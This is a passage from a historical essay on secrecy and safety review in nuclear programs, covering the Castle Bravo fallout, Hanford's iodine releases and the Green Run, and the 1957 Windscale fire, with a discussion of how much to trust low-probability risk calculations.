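Fallout began to settle on Rongelap at about 10 a.m. By 2:50 p.m. an automatic radiation monitor on Rongerik, where the task force had a weather station, had gone off its scale. The commanders doubted the reading because a survey aircraft had reported clean air in the area, but the aircraft had changed its route and never passed near the atoll. That evening the commanders asked for two more surveys, but the orders sat in their ship's radio room for about 12 hours.

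The table gives Kunkle and Ristvet's figures. The task force's limit for its personnel was 3.9 roentgens. The roentgen is a unit of exposure to gamma radiation.

| Atoll | People | Estimated exposure (roentgens) | Evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rongerik | 28 American servicemen | 78 | March 2 |
| Rongelap | 64 | 130 | March 3 |
| Ailinginae | 18 | 80 | March 3 |
| Utirik | 154 | 17 | March 4 |
| Ailuk | about 400 | 13 | No |

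Two more ships were available to evacuate Ailuk. Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that an evacuation on March 4 would have cut the residents' exposure to about a third. The commanders left them there because they expected no medical problems from the exposure, although it was several times what they allowed their own staff.

Many people from Rongelap suffered skin burns and hair loss, and their blood counts fell. They returned home in 1957, but the National Security Archive reports that the atoll was still seriously contaminated. In 1985 more than 300 people left again on a Greenpeace ship.

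The fallout also reached the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese tuna boat with 23 men aboard. It was fishing about 85 miles east of the explosion, outside the zone the United States had closed to shipping. The zone's boundary would have been a poor guide to safety anyway, because it was meant to stop foreign governments from learning how powerful the bombs were. The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. Kunkle and Ristvet report that some of the task force's doctors blamed his treatment, which included dozens of transfusions, more than the radiation. The National Security Archive attributes his death to liver ailments that the radiation may have aggravated.

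### How the news came out

The AEC had not planned to announce any of this. *Draft AEC-DOD Statement* (Salisbury, 1954), a March 5 memo from the agency's head of information, proposed a statement to be used only if reporters asked. On March 11 the AEC did issue a statement, which called the test routine and the evacuation a precaution. It conceded that people had been "unexpectedly exposed to some radiation" but added, "There were no burns. All were reported well." The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* reproduces the statement alongside a serviceman's letters home about burned islanders.

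Most of the burns took two weeks or more to appear, so the denial may have been sincere. But 18 of the 64 people from Rongelap had arrived at the Navy's clinic on March 4 with itching, burning skin and eyes, and some had felt sick.

Three days after the statement, the Lucky Dragon reached its home port of Yaizu. The crew were ill, Japanese doctors and reporters could see them, and the AEC had no authority over any of them. The story was in the international press by March 16.

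At a news conference on March 31, 1954, Eisenhower turned the questions over to Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman (Eisenhower 1954, *The President's News Conference*). Strauss admitted that the yield had been "about double that of the calculated estimate" and blamed the fallout on a wind that had "failed to follow the predictions" (Footage Farm, *Atomic Energy Lewis L Strauss on Bravo Hydrogen Bomb Test Radioactivity*). Nine days later the task force told AEC headquarters that the actual winds had differed only slightly from the forecast. The government still blamed the wind in May, when it prepared a reply to the Marshall Islanders' petition to the United Nations.

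Secrecy also hindered the crew's treatment. According to the National Security Archive, American specialists refused for security reasons to tell the Japanese doctors what was in the ash.

### A formula for flawed arguments

Bravo is one of the main examples in a paper about how much to trust a reassuring calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really given the risk on the condition that its own argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

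P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that." The first part is roughly the number in the report, and the second is the risk that remains because the report may be wrong.

Suppose, using invented inputs, that scientists compute a risk of 3 in a million, the figure often attributed to Compton, and that there is a 1 percent chance their argument has a serious flaw. If it does, suppose the risk of disaster is 0.1 percent. The case where the argument is sound adds 0.000003 × 0.99, or just under 3 in a million, to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.01, or 10 in a million. The total is about 13 in a million, and more than three quarters of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Even if the scientists reduced their computed risk to zero, 10 in a million would remain.

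"Probing the Improbable" divides flaws into three kinds: an inadequate background theory, a model that leaves out something important, and a mistake in the arithmetic. It classes Bravo's yield as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the physics in general but left out a reaction that mattered. The fallout forecast failed in much the same way.

The failure rate of arguments is hard to measure. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher, though biomedicine may be a poor guide to bomb physics. Longer arguments have more steps that could contain an error. One safety analysis for the Brookhaven collider used about 30 steps to conclude that a certain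 risk was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the computed risk.

Two outside researchers found a flaw in that analysis after the collider had been running for five years. When they corrected it, the estimated risk was even lower. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, which is why the formula needs a separate number for the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed.

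Some critics object that this reasoning would apply even to dropping a pencil, since nobody can rule out that doing so will somehow destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. The correction matters only when the computed risk is very small, because a small chance of error hardly changes an estimate of 10 percent. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny," so the formula matters most when someone claims to have shown that the risk is negligible.

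### What outside reviewers could change

External review mainly affects the chance that the safety argument is flawed. If reviewers find a flaw, the program can repair the argument or stop the work. If good reviewers search hard and find nothing, a flaw becomes less likely. In the illustration, reducing the chance of a flaw from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would bring the total risk from 13 in a million to about 4 in a million.

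A second argument that does not depend on the first can help even more. If each has a 1 percent chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, both will be flawed in only one case in 10,000. But it is hard to guarantee that the flaws are unrelated. Months before Bravo, a Navy laboratory made its own fallout estimate using a different method, scaling up measurements from a small surface explosion in Nevada. That estimate also wrongly placed the inhabited atolls far outside the dangerous area.

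Reviewers would find it much harder to assess the 0.1 percent, the risk of disaster if the argument fails. There is usually no data on this risk, and the total depends heavily on it. If it were 5 percent, the total in the illustration would be about 500 in a million. Reviewers also can't decide how much risk is acceptable or make anyone act on their findings. For example, in July 1953 Harold Plank, who had directed the sampling aircraft at the Mike test, wrote a letter reporting possible fallout from the stratospheric part of Mike's cloud. The task force's scientific director received the letter, but before Bravo the staff treated the question as mostly academic.

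### Does Bravo count against the ignition calculation?

Los Alamos miscalculated Castle Bravo's yield even though it had worked on that problem for longer, and with better knowledge, than on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Ord thinks the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1 percent, and because of Bravo he doubts that it was.

The yield error is weak evidence for this because the designers were predicting the most likely yield, and such a prediction can be too high or too low. The ignition report instead set a deliberately pessimistic limit. The better comparison is the upper limit Los Alamos set for Bravo's yield, and the actual yield was about at that limit.

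The fallout forecast is more troubling because it was also meant to be cautious. Its margins allowed for the uncertainties the planners had thought of, such as particle size and the spread of the debris, but the fatal mistake was about the shape of the cloud. Ord and colleagues warn that conservative assumptions are not enough if the theory or the model itself may be wrong. The ignition report could have failed in the same way if air could burn by some process that the report did not cover.

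It did have better protection against error than the fallout forecast, because several of its estimates would have had to be badly wrong at once for its conclusion to fail. One wrong assumption about the cloud was enough to put Rongelap in danger. Bravo is a good reason not to treat the chance of a flaw as zero, even when the scientists are excellent and have tried to be careful. But we cannot infer from Bravo whether that chance was 1 percent or 0.01 percent, because people remember the test for having gone wrong.

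## Hanford: contamination measured in secret

The world learned about Bravo's fallout within about two weeks because a fishing boat carried sick men into a Japanese port. The contamination around Hanford, the plutonium factory in southeastern Washington State, caused no burns or sudden illness for an outside doctor to notice, and most of the story stayed secret for four decades. Hanford's managers knew about the contamination almost from the start. Their skilled staff measured radioactivity in the air, on plants and in farm animals, and kept careful records.

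Much of what is now known comes from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton appointed in 1994 and which reported in 1995.

### From the fuel to the thyroid

Hanford's reactors bombarded uranium-238 with neutrons, which turned some of it into plutonium. Workers then dissolved the used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. The fuel also contained fission products, the radioactive fragments of split uranium nuclei. Most of these stayed in the liquid, which the plant could store. But one, iodine-131, escaped as a gas, went up a tall stack and settled on the surrounding countryside.

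Cows and goats grazed on the contaminated pasture, and the iodine passed into their milk. In people it collects in the thyroid, which uses iodine to make hormones and absorbs the radioactive kind as readily as the ordinary kind. Young children are the most exposed because they drink a lot of milk and their thyroids are small, so the same amount of iodine gives each gram of tissue a larger dose. ATSDR, the federal agency that studies toxic exposures, reports in *More About the Hanford I-131 Releases* that the highest doses went to children up to five years old in Adams, Benton and Franklin counties. The National Academies' *Hanford Site History* cites an estimate that iodine-131 accounts for over 90 percent of the radiation dose attributable to Hanford.

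The simplest way to limit iodine releases is to let the fuel cool before dissolving it. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity about every eight days, so fuel that has cooled for 16 days still has a quarter of its original iodine-131, while fuel that has cooled for 90 days has less than one part in 2,000. During the war, Hanford dissolved its fuel after only a few days because the government wanted plutonium quickly. The National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions* gives this short cooling time as the main reason most of the iodine escaped between 1944 and 1947.

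In those four years, Hanford released about 685,000 curies of iodine-131. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.) The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania released about 15 curies of iodine-131, and the Chernobyl disaster released about 17 million.

### What the plant's own monitors could change

The Health Instrument Divisions, led by the medical physicist Herbert Parker, were responsible for radiation safety at Hanford. Parker's staff worked for the company that ran the plant, first DuPont and then General Electric, so they answered to the same management that had to deliver the plutonium.

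Hanford's health physicists, who specialized in radiation protection, recognized early that iodine was the most urgent hazard to the surrounding area. ACHRE describes three methods they adopted over the years. They timed emissions for weather that would keep concentrated iodine off the ground near the plant, they let fuel cool for longer, and from 1948 they used scrubbers or filters to take iodine out of the exhaust. The scrubbers removed an estimated 90 percent of the iodine. By 1949 the fuel usually cooled for 90 to 100 days, and daily emissions had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak.

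That is a large improvement, and without the group's measurements the managers would hardly have known what to fix. But most of it came after the war, when the pressure for plutonium had eased and the plant had a new owner, the AEC. In 1947 the AEC set up an advisory panel to review safety at sites that had largely run themselves until then. The panel concluded that the degree of risk justified in wartime was "no longer appropriate." The next year the AEC formed a Stack Gas Working Group, whose chairman wrote that because the risks were so uncertain, "no limit short of zero should be considered satisfactory for the present." Letting fuel stand for three months required no new invention, but it delayed the plutonium, and Parker's group could not impose that delay on a wartime program.

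Secrecy also limited what the monitors could do off the site. During the war, DuPont proposed a practice evacuation, but General Groves refused because it "would cause a complete breakdown in the security of the project." In 1946, when the monitors wanted to know whether iodine was building up in livestock, they could not simply ask farmers for permission to measure their animals.

Karl Herde, a Hanford biologist, later described how he secretly measured contamination in farm animals. Two security agents, whom he called "the best straight faced 'liars' I had ever known," drove him around farms in the Yakima valley. They introduced him as Dr. George Herd of the Department of Agriculture, who was testing an instrument that could judge the "health and vigor" of animals. Every farmer cooperated, and Herde took his readings by holding the instrument's probe over an animal's thyroid while the owner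 was looking at the next animal or at a distraction the agents had invented.

Herde measured iodine in the thyroids of farm animals while deceiving the farmers, who knew what the animals ate and who drank the milk. Hanford's staff did not realize in the 1940s that people were exposed mainly through milk from animals grazing on contaminated pasture. Their limit for iodine on vegetation was meant to prevent injury to livestock. A dairy scientist or country doctor who saw the measurements might have asked about milk, though there is no way to know, and the science of how radioactive materials move through food was very young. But because of the secrecy, only a small group of people, mostly trained in physics and chemistry, could consider the question.

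### The Green Run

On the night of December 2, 1949, workers at Hanford's T plant began dissolving uranium fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, with the scrubbers off. They were deliberately causing the kind of radioactive release that Hanford's safety staff had spent years learning to prevent. The operation became known as the Green Run because fuel that fresh is called "green."

Its purpose was espionage. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August. American aircraft detected the debris, and Jack Healy of Parker's group also detected it by accident, with an air filter he had put on nearby Rattlesnake Mountain for a different study. The United States wanted to know how much plutonium the Soviets were making, and the Air Force hoped to find Soviet plutonium plants by detecting the radioactive gases they give off.

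The Air Force had already practiced detecting releases from American plants. In twenty flights at Oak Ridge, its instruments picked up releases as far as fifteen miles away. In three flights at Hanford, they detected nothing beyond two miles because the plant had become so much cleaner. On October 25, 1949, representatives of the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric agreed to make Hanford's releases easier to detect by having the plant release more contamination for one night.

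Based on the rate of radioactive decay, the short cooling time left the fuel with about 600 to 1,400 times as much iodine-131 as it would have held after the usual 90 to 100 days. Turning off the scrubbers increased the release another tenfold.

The Green Run released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131 and an even larger amount of radioactive xenon, which is chemically inert and disperses. The iodine release was about twice what the planners had expected, and nobody has explained the difference. Maurice Robkin's 1992 recalculation put the iodine at about 11,000 curies, give or take 30 percent. Either figure is only 1 or 2 percent of what Hanford had released from 1944 to 1947, but the Green Run was almost certainly the site's largest single-day release, even counting the war years.

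The plan called for no rain, fog or low cloud, and a light or moderate wind from the west or southwest. A layer of warm air was to hold the gases aloft at a low altitude, and they were to thin out well before reaching the ground. Some of these requirements were for the convenience of the aircraft, but they were close to the ones Hanford normally followed to protect its neighbors.

The weather was unfavorable. Healy told ACHRE that he decided on the evening of December 2 to go ahead anyway and did not recall any pressure from the Air Force. Others involved gave congressional investigators conflicting accounts. In one, the AEC was reluctant and the Air Force ordered the test. The gases stayed over the area for several days until a storm carried them north-northeast.

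Many workers, including many from Parker's group, took samples. So much iodine had landed near the stack that it contaminated their equipment, which made it hard to tell radioactivity in the environment from radioactivity on the instruments. They also lost a weather balloon, and some air pumps failed. Still, they recorded readings on vegetation up to 400 times the "permissible permanent concentration." Animal thyroids contained up to about 80 times the corresponding limit. Contamination exceeded Hanford's limit for vegetation as far away as Spokane, more than 100 miles to the northeast, and The Dalles in Oregon.

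These limits were set for permanent contamination, but iodine-131 decays. A reading 400 times the limit would fall below it in about ten weeks through decay alone. The figure is therefore less alarming than it seems, though a child could drink a lot of contaminated milk in that time. In the 1990s, Washington officials would have intervened to protect the food supply at levels not much above the old limit.

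Parker reported that month that the risk to personnel had been "negligible." But the contamination had come close enough to significant levels, and had spread differently enough from the forecast, that his divisions "would resist a proposed repetition of the tests." This was the in-house monitors' clearest objection in the episode, and it came after the release. Until then, they had supported the test. Healy, who worked for the safety organization, helped plan it, chose the night and co-wrote the report on the results. He later suggested that Parker would have objected strongly if he had known about milk.

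Nobody told the people living downwind about the Green Run. ACHRE accepts that there were good reasons to hide its purpose, since the Soviets could have taken countermeasures if they knew how the Air Force meant to find their plants. But it distinguishes hiding a hazard's purpose from hiding its existence. The public knew that atomic bomb tests took place, for example, even though the bombs' design was secret. A warning at Hanford would have let people stay indoors or change what they ate, though in 1949 it might have left out the most important advice, to stop giving children fresh milk, because the experts did not know to give it.

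The test may not have had much intelligence value, either. The aircraft did detect the gases more than 100 miles from the stack, in what the participants called the worst possible weather for the purpose. But the Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work do not mention the Green Run. A secret AEC review of detection methods in 1952 mentioned it only in a list of past uses of a certain instrument. The review's information on how to recognize a plutonium plant came from Hanford's routine environmental surveys.

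### Lawsuits, public opinion and security

In October 1949, less than three weeks before the meeting that approved the Green Run, the AEC decided to publish a pamphlet on how it handled radioactive waste, hoping to "dispel and allay possible latent hysteria." The Defense Department had objected that any description of Hanford's pollution controls might help the Soviets hide their own plants. The AEC published the pamphlet without specific numbers.

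The Defense Department was worried about an enemy, and the AEC about the American public. The AEC's worry appears in memoranda that stayed secret for decades, most of them about medical reports. Near the end of the war, doctors working with the Manhattan Project began injecting hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains and excretes it. In December 1946 one of the project's senior medical officers recommended declassifying a report on two of these patients because it revealed nothing beyond what the rules allowed.

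ACHRE found the reply at Oak Ridge. On February 28, 1947, an AEC declassification officer called the report "the most dangerous" because it might expose the experimenters and the government to a "devastating lawsuit." On March 19, Major Brundage, the head of the AEC's Medical Division, agreed that releasing the report would be unwise, "primarily because of medical legal aspects." He added that researchers outside the AEC did not need it because they could not get plutonium.

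Other officials turned this reasoning into general guidance:

- On April 17, 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood wrote to H. A. Fidler, who handled declassification, that the AEC should not release documents on human experiments that might have an "adverse effect on public opinion" or lead to "legal suits."
- On September 12, 1947, Albert Holland, the AEC's acting medical adviser, proposed that documents giving information on "known medical or public health hazards" should be confidential. Medical and biological reports could be unclassified if, among other conditions, they would not cause "mass hysteria on the part of employees or the public" or bring claims against the AEC.
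- On December 20, 1948, Clyde Wilson, the chief of the AEC's Insurance Branch, reviewed a report on blood changes in ten Los Alamos workers. He warned of "a shattering effect on the morale of the employees" if they learned there was reason to question the safety standards they worked under.

The AEC left that report unclassified, against Wilson's wishes. But until at least April 1949, an insurance office reviewed health research before it was released. Meanwhile, the AEC publicly maintained that it limited secrecy in science to matters of national security.

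Holland's proposal bears most directly on Hanford, because a plume of iodine over farmland is a public health hazard. Haywood's order covers only experiments on people, and the Green Run was not one, since its planners wanted to study detection rather than health. The memo writers' motives are also uncertain. ACHRE notes that some of them may have believed that turning the public against the weapons program would itself endanger national security. The DOE could find only fragments of the records of the Insurance and Declassification Branches.

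The best evidence from Hanford itself concerns the Columbia River. The plant pumped river water through its reactors to cool them, held it briefly and returned it to the river. Neutrons in the reactors made some of the material in the water radioactive, and fish concentrated one of the products, phosphorus-32, in their bodies. In 1954, during a large expansion of Hanford, Parker warned that parts of the river might have to be closed to public fishing. He and others pointed out that a closure could substantially affect public relations. Officials also worried that a foreign analyst could work out Hanford's plutonium output from the contamination.

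Both concerns were real, and both were reasons to withhold information. For many years Hanford gave the public no warning about the fish and no figures. ACHRE concludes more generally that the government concealed environmental releases for reasons that "included but were not limited to national security." An outsider could not have told which reason applied in a given case, because the classification stamp would have looked the same.

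A 1951 presidential order restricted classification to national security, but older practices continued. The AEC withheld the full report on the plutonium injections from the public until 1971, even though the plutonium safety rules for its workers were based on the report's data. The AEC's 1947 rules allowed officials to declassify a secret human experiment only if the patient had consented in writing and might have benefited. None of the seventeen injections given before those rules met these conditions, and ACHRE points out that the experiments that broke the rules therefore had to stay secret.

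### How the record opened

Residents and reporters uncovered Hanford's releases, not inspectors or a congressional committee. In the mid-1980s, people living near the plant, a local group called the Hanford Education Action League, and Karen Dorn Steele, a reporter at *The Spokesman-Review* in Spokane, pressed for Hanford's early records. In February 1986 the DOE released 19,000 pages. According to ACHRE, reporters and residents who searched them found references to the "Green Run." Two routine reports from Parker's old divisions mentioned a production run with "green" fuel.

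The government declassified the main 1950 report on the test in stages, and only after further requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the 1966 law that lets citizens ask for government records. Senator John Glenn then asked the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, whether there had been other secret releases, and in 1993 it reported twelve. The Defense Department and the DOE searched their own files, and the count rose to several hundred, most of them from tests of bomb components at Los Alamos and of radiological weapons in Utah. By then Congress had already created an outside safety board for the weapons plants.

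The documents also allowed analysts to estimate how much radioactive material Hanford had released. The government-funded Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project began with the plant's daily operating records. *Iodine-131 releases from the Hanford Site, 1944–1947* describes how, for the early years, analysts tracked each load of fuel from the reactor to the dissolving tank and calculated how much iodine remained when workers dissolved it. They then used statistical models to estimate hourly releases, allowing for uncertainty in the data. Other models used weather data to estimate where the iodine spread and how much reached food and people.

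In 1991, the Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction (HEDR) project first estimated that the plant had released 400,000 curies of iodine-131 from 1944 to 1947. It raised the estimate to 685,000 after finding plant records that had been retired to storage. The National Academies' *Objectives and Goals of HEDR*, part of an outside review of the project, judged the new figure reasonably complete, although it might not clearly account for accidents and filter failures. The project's total for all years is about 740,000 curies, which leaves about 55,000 for the years after 1947, roughly a seventh of it from the Green Run.

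The project found that five radioactive substances delivered more than 94 percent of the dose from the river: phosphorus-32, zinc-65, arsenic-76, sodium-24 and neptunium-239. The risk depended heavily on what people ate. A 1963 Hanford monitoring report identified phosphorus-32 in local fish as the plant's most significant source of exposure and described all the plant's releases as well within national limits.

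Outsiders could do this work only because Parker's group and the plant operators had written so much down. An operator that had avoided measuring its contamination would have been much harder to hold to account. But people who had been children in 1945 were past forty before the records were of any use to them.

### The dispute over illness

The plant's own records establish beyond reasonable doubt that the releases happened, but the effects on people's health are much less certain.

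For the Green Run alone, ACHRE estimated 0.04 fatal cancers among 30,000 exposed people, so the release probably killed nobody. For the routine releases of 1945 to 1947, it expected about 1.6 thyroid cancers in a group of 3,200. Many residents could not reconcile these figures with what they saw around them. Tom Bailie, who farmed near Hanford, showed the committee a map of what he called a "death mile," where he said every family that had drunk the water and milk had thyroid problems, handicapped children or cancer.

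The main attempt to settle the matter was the Hanford Thyroid Disease Study, by the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle. Its researchers used birth records to find people born between 1940 and 1946 to mothers living in seven counties of eastern Washington. They examined 3,440 of them in the 1990s and estimated each person's thyroid dose from where they had lived and how much milk they had drunk as children. The average was about 174 milligrays, more than a hundred times what natural radiation delivers in a year.

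The researchers compared people in this group who had received higher and lower doses. If Hanford's iodine had caused much thyroid disease, the disease should have been more common at higher doses. The researchers found no such pattern for cancer or for more common disorders such as an underactive thyroid. Many participants had thyroid disease, but it is common everywhere, which may explain how Bailie's neighbors could be ill without Hanford being the cause.

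When the researchers announced a draft of these results in 1999, residents and some scientists objected. The dose estimates relied on people's memories of what a child had drunk fifty years earlier, and random errors of that kind tend to hide a real relationship. A National Academies committee praised the study's design but thought the researchers had overstated its power to detect an effect and presented the result to the public as more conclusive than it was. The researchers reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the doses, and their final report in 2002 reached the same conclusion.

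The study is good evidence against an epidemic of thyroid disease from Hanford, but much weaker evidence against a few extra cancers. If ACHRE's estimate was about right, a study of this size would have included only one or two additional cases, too few to detect reliably. Iodine-131 can cause thyroid cancer, as the sharp rise among children who drank contaminated milk after Chernobyl showed.

ACHRE had predicted that people like Bailie would not believe any federally funded study, however sound, and that secrecy would therefore deprive them of any reassurance a study might have given. FYI's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's judgment that the physical harm was "probably less than the damage" from the secrecy and the dishonesty that followed. That seems right for the Green Run, but for the 1945 releases it depends on how much physical harm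 they caused, which the thyroid study could not fully determine.

Starting in 1990, thousands of residents sued DuPont, General Electric and other Hanford contractors. The government had agreed to cover the companies' liability and paid for their defense. In 2005 the first six cases went before juries, which had to decide whether radioactive iodine from Hanford had more likely than not caused each person's illness. Two people with thyroid cancer won a total of a little over half a million dollars, and the other four plaintiffs lost, one after a retrial. An appeals court later upheld both awards and sent some of the lost cases back for new trials. Most of the remaining plaintiffs settled or dropped out, and the last cases ended in 2015, seventy years after the largest releases.

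## Windscale and Mayak: accident inquiries under secrecy

In the autumn of 1957, the plutonium factories at Mayak in the Soviet Union and Windscale in Britain had serious accidents within two weeks of each other. Hanford's iodine releases had been routine or, in the Green Run, deliberate, but these accidents had to be explained, and both governments investigated in secret. Britain published a shortened account within a month and the full report thirty years later, while the Soviet Union did not acknowledge its accident until 1989.

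### How the fire started

Windscale, on the coast of northwest England, had two reactors, called piles, that made plutonium for British bombs. Each was a large block of graphite, which slows neutrons and so keeps the chain reaction going. Workers pushed uranium rods, sealed in aluminum cans, into horizontal channels through the block. Hanford cooled its reactors with river water, but the British lacked a suitable site for that and feared what would happen if the water failed. They used fans instead, which blew air through the channels and up a chimney about 400 feet tall. The air could feed a fire, and it would carry anything that escaped from the fuel up the chimney.

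Neutrons also knock carbon atoms in graphite out of place. The displaced atoms store energy, which can escape suddenly as heat if enough builds up. This is called Wigner energy, after the physicist Eugene Wigner. According to *A Significant Moment in the Development of Nuclear Liability and Compensation* (Batten, 2011), Wigner warned the British about it during a visit. The British had little experience of their own with irradiated graphite, and the American secrecy law of 1946 barred even allies from Restricted Data.

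After one pile heated up unexpectedly, the operators began to release the energy stored in the graphite deliberately. They used the chain reaction to warm the graphite until the displaced atoms slipped back into position. This gave off more heat, which spread through the block and freed more atoms. The procedure became less reliable over the years and left pockets of stored energy behind. According to the safety specialist David Mosey, cited in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the person in charge had no formal written guidance except a memo of fewer than a hundred words.

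The government wanted to test a hydrogen bomb before an international agreement could ban such tests. The bomb program needed tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and there was no time to build a new reactor, so engineers at Windscale loaded Pile 1 with cartridges of lithium and magnesium, which produce tritium when bombarded with neutrons but also burn easily. To raise output, they trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel cans, which made the fuel run hotter. Technical staff warned about these changes, but their superiors went ahead. The changes also moved the hottest parts of the core. The designers had placed the thermocouples to suit the original pattern of heat, so the operators had no temperature readings from some of the hottest places.

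On October 7, 1957, the staff began another release of Wigner energy. Most of the temperature readings soon fell, and the staff, thinking the release was dying out, heated the pile again the next morning while parts of it were still getting hotter. The official inquiry thought that this second heating had probably burst at least one fuel can, and that the exposed uranium had then oxidized, giving off enough heat to start a fire. It could not rule out that a lithium-magnesium cartridge had burned first.

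By October 10 one thermocouple showed a steady rise in temperature, and detectors in the chimney picked up radioactivity. The operators assumed that a can had burst, as others had before, and turned up the fans to cool the pile. The extra air fed a fire that may already have been burning for two days. Two men discovered the fire when they removed a plug at the front of the reactor and saw red-hot fuel.

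Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, took off his radiation badge so that nobody could send him home for exceeding the dose limit, and climbed to the top of the pile. He estimated that about 120 channels were burning. Men cleared fuel from the surrounding channels to make a firebreak and tried to ram the burning cans out with steel rods, but the cans had warped and stuck. They also tried carbon dioxide, which had little effect on the fire.

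The remaining option was water, which might react with the hot metal to produce hydrogen, and an explosion could have blown out the chimney's filters. Water also slows neutrons, the effect that the Army had not known about at Oak Ridge, so flooding the channels might have restarted the chain reaction. But the managers had heard that if the graphite got much hotter than 1,200°C, its remaining Wigner energy might ignite the whole pile. On the morning of October 11, Tuohy had the hoses turned on, gently at first. The water had little effect, but the fire died down after he shut off the air.

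### Cockcroft's follies

The chimney had filters because a junior physicist had worried about such a fire. In 1947 Terence Price, newly recruited to the program's research laboratory at Harwell, calculated what would happen if a pile caught fire and its cooling air went out unfiltered. Leonard Owen, who chaired the design committee for the piles, told him, "Don't be so silly lad." Owen thought nobody could filter the two tons of air that would go up the chimney every second. The minutes of the meeting did not record Price's concern.

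Price took it to the head of Harwell's reactors, who took it to the laboratory's director, Sir John Cockcroft. Cockcroft came back from a trip to the United States convinced that the piles needed filters. By then the chimneys were too far along to put them at the base, so the builders hoisted them to the top, where they formed bulges visible for miles. Staff in the office of Christopher Hinton, who was in charge of building the plant, called them "Cockcroft's follies."

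The usual estimate is that the filters caught about 95 percent of the radioactive dust from the fire. They stopped much less of the iodine, which escaped largely as a vapor. The NDA's *Sixty two years on*, a history by the public body now dismantling the piles, credits the filters with preventing a catastrophe. That is probably fair, since the dust included long-lived substances that could have contaminated farmland for decades.

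So an objection from inside a secret program could succeed, but it needed a physicist willing to go around the committee chairman and a director with enough standing to impose an expensive change on another part of the organization. The staff who objected to the tritium cartridges in the 1950s faced a deadline for the hydrogen bomb, and their objections failed.

### Milk, iodine and polonium

People near Windscale learned of the fire within days, rather than four decades late like Hanford's neighbors. British scientists knew by then that iodine-131 reached children through milk, and they began testing local supplies at once. Batten cites an October 14 report in *The Times* that announced a ban on milk from nearby farms, though it called the fire a "mishap."

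Officials set a limit for milk that was meant to keep any child's thyroid dose below 200 milligrays (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024, *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I*). The ban lasted about six weeks in the worst-affected area, and farmers poured some three million liters down the drain. Monitors measured doses of up to 160 milligrays in children, but a child they did not measure could have received as much as 360. The Atomic Energy Authority, the state corporation that ran Windscale, paid the farmers £60,000 for the lost milk, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It had no insurance for this, and a minister had told the House of Lords the year before that the Authority, like the government, did not insure its plants.

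The pile's instruments recorded little about what escaped, so scientists have had to estimate the release from measurements in the surrounding area. An older estimate put the iodine-131 at 740 terabecquerels (20,000 curies). Garland and Wakeford (2007), in *Atmospheric emissions from the Windscale accident of October 1957*, used a new analysis of the weather and found that the plume had probably spread farther east than earlier assessments indicated. They raised the estimate to 1,800 terabecquerels (about 49,000 curies), which they judged accurate to within a factor of about two. That is roughly six times the Green Run release and about 7 percent of what Hanford released from 1944 to 1947.

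Predictions of the resulting cancers rose too. An official estimate in 1983 was 33 deaths. By 1988 it was about 100 deaths and 90 nonfatal cancers over 40 to 50 years. After the new figures for the release appeared, BBC News' *Windscale fallout underestimated* (2007) put the total at about 240 cases. All these figures were calculated by multiplying small doses to millions of people by an assumed risk per unit of dose. Nobody could detect so few extra cancers in a population that size.

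McNally and colleagues studied people born between 1950 and 1958 in Cumbria, the county around Windscale, where an effect should have been easiest to find. In the areas with high or intermediate contamination, they found five thyroid cancers between 1981 and 2020, compared with about seven expected from the rate in the rest of the county. The most contaminated area had none, but only 643 of the births were there, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a tripling of the rate. The study gives some reassurance about the most exposed children, but it cannot test a prediction of about 60 thyroid cancers across Europe, of which only about eight would have been in Cumbria.

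The fire also released polonium-210, which Windscale made for the initiators of British bombs. When a member of Parliament asked in 1988 for the first official mention of this release, the minister listed two papers that Authority scientists had published in 1958, one of them in *Nature* (Hansard, 1988). Many accounts nonetheless say that the government covered it up. The National Radiological Protection Board, the government's advisers on radiation, did not account for the polonium when it first estimated the fire's effects in the early 1980s, about 25 years after the papers appeared. It returned to the question after press reports, according to a minister's 1983 answer, which compared the average dose from polonium to a week of natural background radiation (Hansard, 1983).

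### Penney's inquiry

On October 15, four days after the fire went out, the Authority appointed a committee of inquiry with the approval of the prime minister, Harold Macmillan. Its chairman was Sir William Penney, who ran Britain's nuclear weapons design. The other members were the deputy director of Harwell and two professors from the Authority's own panel of engineering consultants (Hansard, 1957). The committee worked from October 17 to October 26, interviewing 37 people, some more than once, and examining 73 technical exhibits.

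Two members of Parliament called for an independent committee on the Windscale accident. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told the second, on November 8, that all the real experts were "in one way or another, employed under the Atomic Energy Authority" (Hansard, 1957). This was largely true, because the program had kept its reactors secret for a decade and few people outside it understood them. His claim was less true of medical experts, and the Medical Research Council set up a separate committee to comment on the measures taken to protect the public.

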